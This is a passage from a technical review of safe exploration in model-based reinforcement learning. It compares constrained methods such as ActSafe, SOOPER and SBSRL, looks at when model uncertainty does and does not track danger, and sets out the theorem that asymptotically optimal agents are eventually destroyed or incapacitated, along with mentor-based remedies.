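On the simulated pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode over five seeds. A version that checked the cost only under the mean model exceeded the budget on both tasks, as the similar version of ActSafe had done. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe explored for three episodes or five before turning to the task. The threshold made little difference in the first episode, because the policy with the highest expected reward was already informative.

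In these main experiments, the researchers drew a new random outcome at every step, as ActSafe does, because this takes less computation. Their theorem does not cover this method. In a separate comparison, consistent functions drawn before learning gave similar rewards and also caused no violations, but functions redrawn after each episode caused a few small violations on the cart-pole.

Vignola and colleagues then used the same race-car set-up as in the SOOPER experiments, with five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. They first trained the networks on 25,000 real transitions that a safe but mediocre policy had collected. Over 75 episodes and three seeds, SBSRL earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within its cost budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs.

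In five simulated tasks, SBSRL also stayed within the budget and earned higher rewards than the other methods that stayed within it, including SOOPER. Each result covered 25 runs, from five different sets of initial networks. Vignola and colleagues say that their theorems do not apply to the neural-network version, since nothing ensures that one of five networks is close to the truth. Only experiments therefore support its safety.

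### What each method has to know beforehand

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting point | At least one policy within budget on the real system | A cautious policy within budget under every initially plausible model | At least one policy within budget, with a margin, under every model the prior knowledge allows |
| Other knowledge the safety proof uses | Norm bound B; limits on how fast dynamics and costs change | Norm bound B; limits on how fast dynamics, costs and rewards change | Norm bound B on the error of an initial model |
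| Source of prior knowledge in the larger tests | 200,000 steps without a safety requirement, or a simulator | A simulator or recorded data | Recorded data |

SOOPER depends most heavily on a single policy, because this prior policy may have to take over mid-episode, in states it would not have entered by itself. The handover rule allows for this by estimating the prior's cost from the current state. If a prior is safe only near its usual route, its estimated cost is high elsewhere and it takes over early, provided the model predicts its difficulties there. The prior can also show the agent how to do the task. When Wendl and colleagues tried three priors with different degrees of caution on one simulated task, SOOPER stayed within the budget and reached a similar final reward with all of them.

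ActSafe can start from any policy that is safe on the real system, but that policy helps little if the model is so uncertain that no other policy passes the worst-case test. SBSRL is stricter and requires an initial policy that is safe under every model the prior knowledge allows. If the simulator is poor, B must be large to cover its errors, which makes such a policy harder to find and increases the number of samples the proof requires.

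All three methods also need an external reset to return the agent to the start after each episode. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning in one continuous run to future work. Without resets, the agent would need a way back from wherever it explored, which an expected-cost budget does not ensure.

Recorded data still require a safe policy to collect them. In a second race-car experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's prior on 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, instead of in a simulator. SOOPER again improved on the prior and stayed within the budget, but the policy that collected those transitions came from the simulator.

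## When model uncertainty does not track danger

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all start with a cost that defines harm, and use the model's uncertainty to estimate that cost more cautiously. A simpler approach leaves out the cost and treats uncertainty itself as the danger. In *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, Radic Webster and Flach (2021) penalised action sequences for which an ensemble's predictions had high variance. Their agent stayed in familiar parts of the state space without any explicit constraint, but it earned less reward. Such a penalty protects an agent only if the unfamiliar states are also the dangerous ones.

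### A robot among twelve obstacles

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this assumption on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot measured distances with 32 lidar beams but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step, its planner simulated 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and chose the one with the lowest total of

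distance to the goal at the end + λ × risk

plus a small charge for large actions. Wang kept the learned model and the planner the same and changed only the risk term. In one version, it was the model's uncertainty, measured by the disagreement between three networks. The other versions used the shortest distance to an obstacle along the path, the time until the robot would come within 40 centimetres of one, or the output of a *learned danger predictor*. This was a small network, trained on past collisions, that estimated how likely an action was to cause a collision at the next step.

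The table shows the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Every condition used the same 200 layouts.

| Weight λ | Model uncertainty | Distance | Time to collision | Danger predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 34 | 1 | 11 | 14 |

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent amounts to 16 extra collisions, and Wang gives no significance test for it. If the two sets of episodes had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence that the uncertainty penalty failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The difference between 34 per cent and the danger predictor's 14 per cent is much too large to be due to chance.

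With λ at 0, the planner had no information about collisions and headed for the goal. The three successful penalties supplied that information, so their large effect shows how much it matters to measure danger at all, but not whether they would beat a method that already had a safety cost.

### Collisions that the model can predict

Wang argues that uncertainty depends on how well the model can predict the next state, which is a separate matter from whether the robot's path crosses a boundary. Once the robot has seen an obstacle, the model may predict the robot's approach to it very accurately. The networks disagreed most in open areas where they had little data. Wang thus argues that the penalty pushed the robot from open space into narrow gaps, where the model's predictions were more confident.

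Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles, 0.04 in open space and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Because the negative correlation is close to zero, these results better explain why the penalty gave no protection than why it might have increased collisions.

Better calibration would not have solved the problem, because a calibrated model can predict with certainty that the robot is about to crash. All the models that Wang trained had passed a calibration test.

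The result comes from a workshop paper that compared the risk signals in one simulated arena, with an ensemble of only three networks. Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent sees only part of the state and the cost changes abruptly. Uncertainty penalties work better, Wang says, when the agent sees the full state and the dynamics are smooth. Wang recommends checking any risk signal against recorded accidents before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3.

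### Why pessimism can still work

The safety proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL require a calibrated model and a worst-case cost that stays within the budget. To see how this differs from penalising uncertainty, suppose the workbench robot has three plans and its model predicts a range for where each would end.

| Plan | Predicted stopping point | Plausible range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
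| Long straight run at a familiar speed | 5 cm past the edge | 4 to 6 cm past | Falls |
| Turn near the edge | 3 cm inside | 2 cm past to 8 cm inside | Falls |
| New manoeuvre in the middle of the bench | 40 cm inside | 30 to 50 cm inside | Stays on |

An agent that minimises uncertainty chooses the straight run and falls, and increasing the uncertainty penalty strengthens its preference for that plan. A pessimistic agent allows only the new manoeuvre, which is the most uncertain of the three plans but stays well away from the edge. If the pessimistic agent also seeks information, its information bonus favours the manoeuvre too.

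SOOPER's results are compatible with Wang's. SOOPER adds its uncertainty penalty to the safety cost. Without that cost, the remaining term would resemble the one Wang tested, and the proof would no longer apply to harm. The proofs also assume that the agent can observe the whole state, but Wang's robot could not.

Experiments on a physical robot support using uncertainty as a check on a danger estimate. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a network to predict the risk of a future safety violation and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. If either the risk or the uncertainty was too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations took over. They tested this on two simulated tasks and on a real arm that had to plug in a USB connector.

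Across the three tasks, using predicted risk and uncertainty together led to 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than using predicted risk alone, and 31.1 per cent fewer than using uncertainty alone. On the real robot arm, adding uncertainty to predicted risk cut the average number of unsafe events in a three-hour training session from 32 to 15. SEVI measures uncertainty about the danger itself, so this uncertainty can be low when the robot's next position is hard to predict but plainly harmless.

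Treating unfamiliar states as hazards can still make sense when the designer has no examples of some kinds of failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes UNISafe, which steers a robot away from both known failures and states where its model is too uncertain. In experiments, it prevented kinds of failure that were missing from its data, though it does not guarantee this. This rule also leaves the robot little room to explore.

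### When the networks agree and are wrong

An uncertainty signal can also miss errors in the model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that ensemble disagreement tracked prediction error in a learned model of a robot, but was better at identifying which simulated runs would go wrong than at identifying when. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. An exploring agent often tries unusual actions, so the lower figure may better describe its situation.

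In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The model's networks had all learned from the same normal ground, so they made similar wrong predictions in the new zone. The disagreement score therefore stayed low throughout the state space, so the existing safety filters let the car hit an obstacle.

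Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the car then observes. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of possible states it allows for, and it assesses safety by the worst state in that range. When the car entered the slippery zone, its prediction errors rose, and the filter steered it away in time. The filter can adapt only after a prediction error, so at least one error must occur without causing harm.

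### Avoiding uncertainty and seeking it

Wang's robot avoided uncertainty, while an agent with an information bonus seeks it. Wang did not test an agent that seeks uncertainty, and turning the penalty into a bonus would not necessarily reverse its effect on collisions. If uncertainty and danger are nearly unrelated, avoiding uncertainty does not protect an agent. In that case, seeking uncertainty does not draw the agent towards hazards in particular, though it may still meet them.

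How closely uncertainty tracks danger also depends on how the agent collected its data. Wang put the obstacles in new random positions in every episode, so the robot had no fixed hazard to avoid and leave unexplored. When the agent avoids a fixed hazard, like the strip along the edge of the bench, uncertainty and danger coincide, much as SAMBA assumes, so avoiding uncertainty protects the agent and seeking it leads towards the hazard.

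An agent that avoids uncertainty can also miss observations it needs. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, describe a wheeled robot that drifts off course and cannot tell whether it has misjudged its position or has a loose wheel. They suggest that it stop pursuing its goal and make test movements to find out which.

Banerjee and Goan's experiments address this only indirectly. They hid some of the sensors of a simulated two-legged robot that had already learned to walk, and changed its dynamics. In one severe case, hiding sensors reduced performance by 19 per cent and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27 per cent, but doing both reduced it by 77 per cent, more than the 46 per cent expected from adding the separate losses. Combining the two problems caused a clear extra loss in only about 13 per cent of 120 configurations. The results show that a fixed policy can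 fail badly when it faces both problems at once, but Banerjee and Goan did not test whether their proposed information-seeking controller would have prevented these failures.

### Separate terms for noise, ignorance and danger

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built a planner called RAZER that treats the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways and measures danger separately. It extends PETS and chooses the plan with the lowest value of

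task cost + a × noise − b × disagreement + M × (number of steps with P(unsafe) > δ)

The noise is the aleatoric standard deviation that the networks predict, and the disagreement is the standard deviation between their predictions. RAZER sums both over the whole plan. The weights are a and b, and M is a large penalty. The planner therefore avoids random outcomes, seeks places where it lacks data, and rejects plans that are too likely to enter a region marked as unsafe. Both kinds of uncertainty affect P(unsafe) because both spread out the predicted states.

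Noise scatters the simulated states, so the networks may start from different states and give different predictions even if they agree about the dynamics. To separate this effect from disagreement about the dynamics, RAZER also simulates the plan using only mean predictions and measures the networks' disagreement in that simulation.

One test was a maze with three bridges over lava. The shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind, another had no walls, and the longest had walls. PETS found a way over the bridge without walls and stopped exploring, while the disagreement bonus led RAZER to explore much more of the maze. Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on the data RAZER had collected. PETS reached the goal in 58 per cent of runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER's success rate rose to 96 per cent as the researchers increased the weight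 on noise, but at very high weights it became so cautious that it moved slowly.

The penalty on noise worked well here because the wind blew the agent into the lava. But noise is not always dangerous. For example, sawdust in the middle of the workbench makes the robot's movements unpredictable but harmless. The 96 per cent figure also comes from planning after exploration, so it excludes any falls while the agent was collecting data.

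The separate safety term covers dangers that are not noisy. In a test with a limit on the half-cheetah's body height, RAZER learned its model from scratch and seldom broke the limit, while PETS often did. On a four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object, RAZER almost always avoided the object but was slightly less accurate at the task. The second test used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks, so it provides little evidence about whether P(unsafe) is reliable when the model is wrong.

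### Fading out the bonus near a catastrophe

RAZER's information bonus stays the same however dangerous a place is, and the safety term has to outweigh it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead reduced the bonus itself near danger. In their method, MBHI, people first label states as safe or catastrophic, and an ensemble of networks learns to predict the labels. The bonus for each step is then

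c × σ² × (1 − B)^α

where σ² is the disagreement about the next state, B is the predicted probability of a catastrophe, c is a weight, and α controls how quickly the bonus fades as B rises.

The same factor applies to the gravel example, where the jump was worth 2.548 nats over five steps and the careful route 1.638. Take α = 1 and suppose the predictor rates the careful route as completely safe. If B is 0.9 at every step of the jump, the jump's value falls to 0.255 nats and the robot stays on the bench. If the predictor does not flag gravel as dangerous and sets B at 0.1, the jump is still worth 2.293 nats, more than the careful route, so the robot jumps.

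MBHI also simulates up to ten steps ahead and replaces the agent's action if it predicts a catastrophe. The planner that chooses the replacement uses a score like SAMBA's, but calculates it from recorded unsafe states in order to avoid them. The agent also receives a penalty that grows with the predicted probability of a catastrophe.

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each. It learned at least as well as the other methods, and had almost no catastrophes in the two simplest tasks, where a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the version where the puck could stop immediately, MBHI learned faster than an earlier method with the same safety check. The researchers credit the exploration bonus, but the two methods also used different penalties. They did not test MBHI without the fading factor, so the factor's contribution to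 safety is unknown.

The danger predictor also has to learn from examples of danger. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the simulated ant. To collect enough catastrophes, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it so the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon. On a physical robot, people would have to intervene before each collision or use records of earlier accidents. The labels also covered only the obstacles in each task. If the predictor gave a new kind of hazard a low probability of catastrophe, the agent would still receive almost the full bonus for exploring it.

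## A theorem on agents that must try everything

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may never find the best way to do its task. A designer could instead require it to keep exploring until it behaves as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that in a dangerous environment, under one mild assumption, such an agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself.

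The theorem applies to a much broader setting than a Markov decision process. The next observation may depend on the agent's whole history, and nobody ever resets the agent. The agent cannot rule out any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

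### What counts as optimal

An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is the history so far, and V^π(h) and V*(h) are the values, from that point on, of the agent's policy and the best policy. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only that the average over time of the gap between these values approaches zero, so the agent may keep making detours that lose a lot of value as long as they become rare.

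The best policy's value and the agent's value are both measured from wherever the agent has ended up. In a trap where every reward is 0, both values are 0, and so is the gap between them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already pointed out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step is asymptotically optimal, "but not very useful". *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this oddity as one reason why researchers usually assume ergodicity, which rules out traps.

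A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best policy from the beginning, so that a fall counted against it. But no agent can meet that standard in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, but meeting it still dooms the agent.

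### Two doors

A hypothetical robot is in a room where it earns a reward of 0.5 at every step. The left door opens onto a passage that leads back to the room. The right door opens onto a pit, where the robot would earn 0 forever. The robot doesn't know any of this.

As long as the robot leaves the right door shut, everything it observes also fits an environment where that door leads to a treasure worth 1 at every later step. If the treasure existed, a robot that stayed in the room would get only half of the possible reward forever. The robot therefore has to open the door to be asymptotically optimal in both environments. In the real one it falls into the pit, where it still satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality. This holds however unlikely the treasure is, because the definition covers every computable environment.

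The left door is also a problem, because the robot can never stop using it. After a hundred uneventful trips, the robot's experience still fits an environment where the treasure appears on trip 101, and another where it appears on trip 102. If a loose floorboard has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the robot on each trip, its chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than 0.005 per cent.

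### The proof

Cohen and colleagues turn this reasoning into what they call the Try Everything Lemma. Take any computable plan of m steps and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The lemma states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that the agent carries out the plan n times and then never again.
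2. Construct an environment that is identical to the real one until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, after which every reward is 1.
3. The agent never makes the extra attempt, so it observes and does the same things in both environments.
4. In the constructed environment, the agent is repeatedly in a position to obtain a value of 1, but its own value stays lower by at least some fixed amount. The gap does not approach zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

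Step 4 assumes that the agent's value in the real environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1 (the *No Heaven Assumption*). This excludes worlds where the agent can earn nearly the maximum reward forever. It allows maximum rewards infinitely often, provided they do not fill most of the agent's planning horizon. If the room with two doors gave a reward of 1 at every step, the robot would have nothing to gain by leaving and could keep both doors shut.

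To get from the lemma to destruction, call an event *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε. The agent tries the plan infinitely often. After N separate attempts, the probability that the event has not happened is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ

which approaches zero. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, including the event that the agent is destroyed. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the result is slightly weaker, because the situation has to recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

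Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They reason that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so a capable agent without any such means must have lost most of its abilities. They acknowledge that the label does not suit a chess program. A robot would also not be incapacitated in any ordinary sense if someone bricked up both doors and it kept earning 0.5 in its room.

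### Exploring for information does not help

The 2019 paper introduced an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, that plans for information over many horizons at once. At most steps, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. At others, it follows an *expedition*, a plan of m steps with the largest expected information gain over those steps. The probability of taking an expedition's next action is

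min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. The upper limit is 1/2 for an expedition of one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three. Inq makes this choice afresh at every step, so long expeditions are rarely completed. The chance of choosing a particular three-step expedition three times in a row is at most about 1 in 47,000.

In the earlier pit example, expeditions of three steps or more take the careful route, but the one-step expedition jumps to gain 1.0 nat. With η = 1, the value Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, Inq would follow the one-step expedition with probability 1/2 at the first opportunity, and its longer expeditions would not lower that probability.

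Removing the short expeditions would not be enough either. The theorem applies to any asymptotically optimal agent, however far ahead it plans, and Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounting keeps its horizon bounded.

Inq's probability of exploring also provably approaches zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite and so it can gain only a finite amount of information. This does not contradict the lemma, because the expected number of times an agent explores can still grow without limit. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can expect to explore about 14 times in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion.

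Thompson sampling, another standard method, has the same problem. The agent picks a model at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that model were true. Sooner or later it picks a model that puts treasure behind the wrong door, and it opens that door. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* describes a method of this kind as "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time".

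Inq's expeditions are based on an agent whose only goal is information. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that this agent ignores noise and learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it does not take.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns agents with a guarantee about reward. A pure knowledge-seeker has no such guarantee. It is probably cautious for the same reason as the far-sighted robot at the pit, so its caution would not keep it off the gravel.

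### Giving up on optimality

One way to avoid this problem is to let the agent decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, maximises its expected reward averaged over all computable environments. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which can be pictured as buttons. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that B never pays and 1/4 that it pays from the start, and its discount factor is 0.9. Pressing B once at the start and then returning to A if it fails is worth

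0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from always pressing A, so the agent should explore. If it presses B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on B. If B starts paying at step 150, the agent will never find out. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

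Stopping early does not guarantee safety either. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its initial beliefs.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. They prove that this probability approaches zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The tradeoff is that Mentee is not guaranteed to find a better policy than the mentor's.

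The experiment tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, Thompson sampling, a third asymptotically optimal agent and the mentor itself, while handing control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison was uneven, since only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

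Mentee can still destroy itself when it is pursuing reward rather than exploring. The guarantee would hold even then, because it only compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current state, and after such damage the mentor could do no better.

Ebtekar and Cohen address this by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most

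1 − (L + 1)p

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once the probability of disaster, p, reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, that probability is 0.2 per cent.

Their proof reverses the argument about heaven. An agent that considers every computable environment cannot rule out that an event it has never seen will lead to −L forever. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy therefore never causes a given simple event unless a mentor has already caused it. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) presented a similar but more complicated agent.

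This protection has serious drawbacks. The value of L that the proof requires doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so the protection works best against disasters that are simple to describe. The agent also avoids harmless new events, including successes beyond the mentors' abilities. It relies on mentors who never cause the disaster themselves, and no computer can run it exactly.

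Even a mentor is not enough without further assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that any algorithm, in general, either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues avoids this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class and that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones. Their agent asks for help when its state is too far from those where it has already received relevant advice. They compare it with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently, so an early catastrophe counts against the agent. The agent's average loss per step and its rate of asking both approach zero as the total number of steps grows.

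The number of requests, leaving aside constant factors, grows as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

for T steps and a state described by n numbers. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests for n = 1 but 251,000 for n = 4. A mentor need not limit what an agent can achieve, however. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states, in which the agent eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

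### Unlimited time and a known safe start

The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent may survive before it is destroyed. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, and each exploration has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. The chance that it has been destroyed is about 13 per cent after a million steps and 19 per cent after a billion, and reaches one half only after roughly 10³⁰ steps. Other agents are destroyed much sooner, as the ones in the grid were, but the theorem gives the same result for both. An engineer who plans to run a robot for 75 episodes therefore learns almost nothing from it about the risk.

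The proof also needs environments that match the real one up to an arbitrary moment and then become perfect. SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant and the calibrated models behind ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL let an agent draw firm conclusions from limited data, which rules out most such environments. These methods also start from something known to be safe and guarantee only the best result within a region they can certify, so the theorem does not apply to them.

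Cohen and colleagues chose such a general setting because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, where the usual simplifying assumptions do not hold. They conclude that the problem is fundamental and that researchers need to decide what safe exploration is meant to achieve. The theorem supports the second conclusion more firmly than the first, because it rules out one ambitious goal but a designer can choose a more modest one. A modest goal does not make an agent safe by itself, however. The greedy robot had no guarantee of optimality and still jumped into the pit on its first step.

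In the room with two doors, a designer who knew that each door's destination never changes could let the robot stop testing the left door after one trip. The robot would still not know what is behind the right door, and could find out safely only from a mentor or from evidence it could collect without opening that door.
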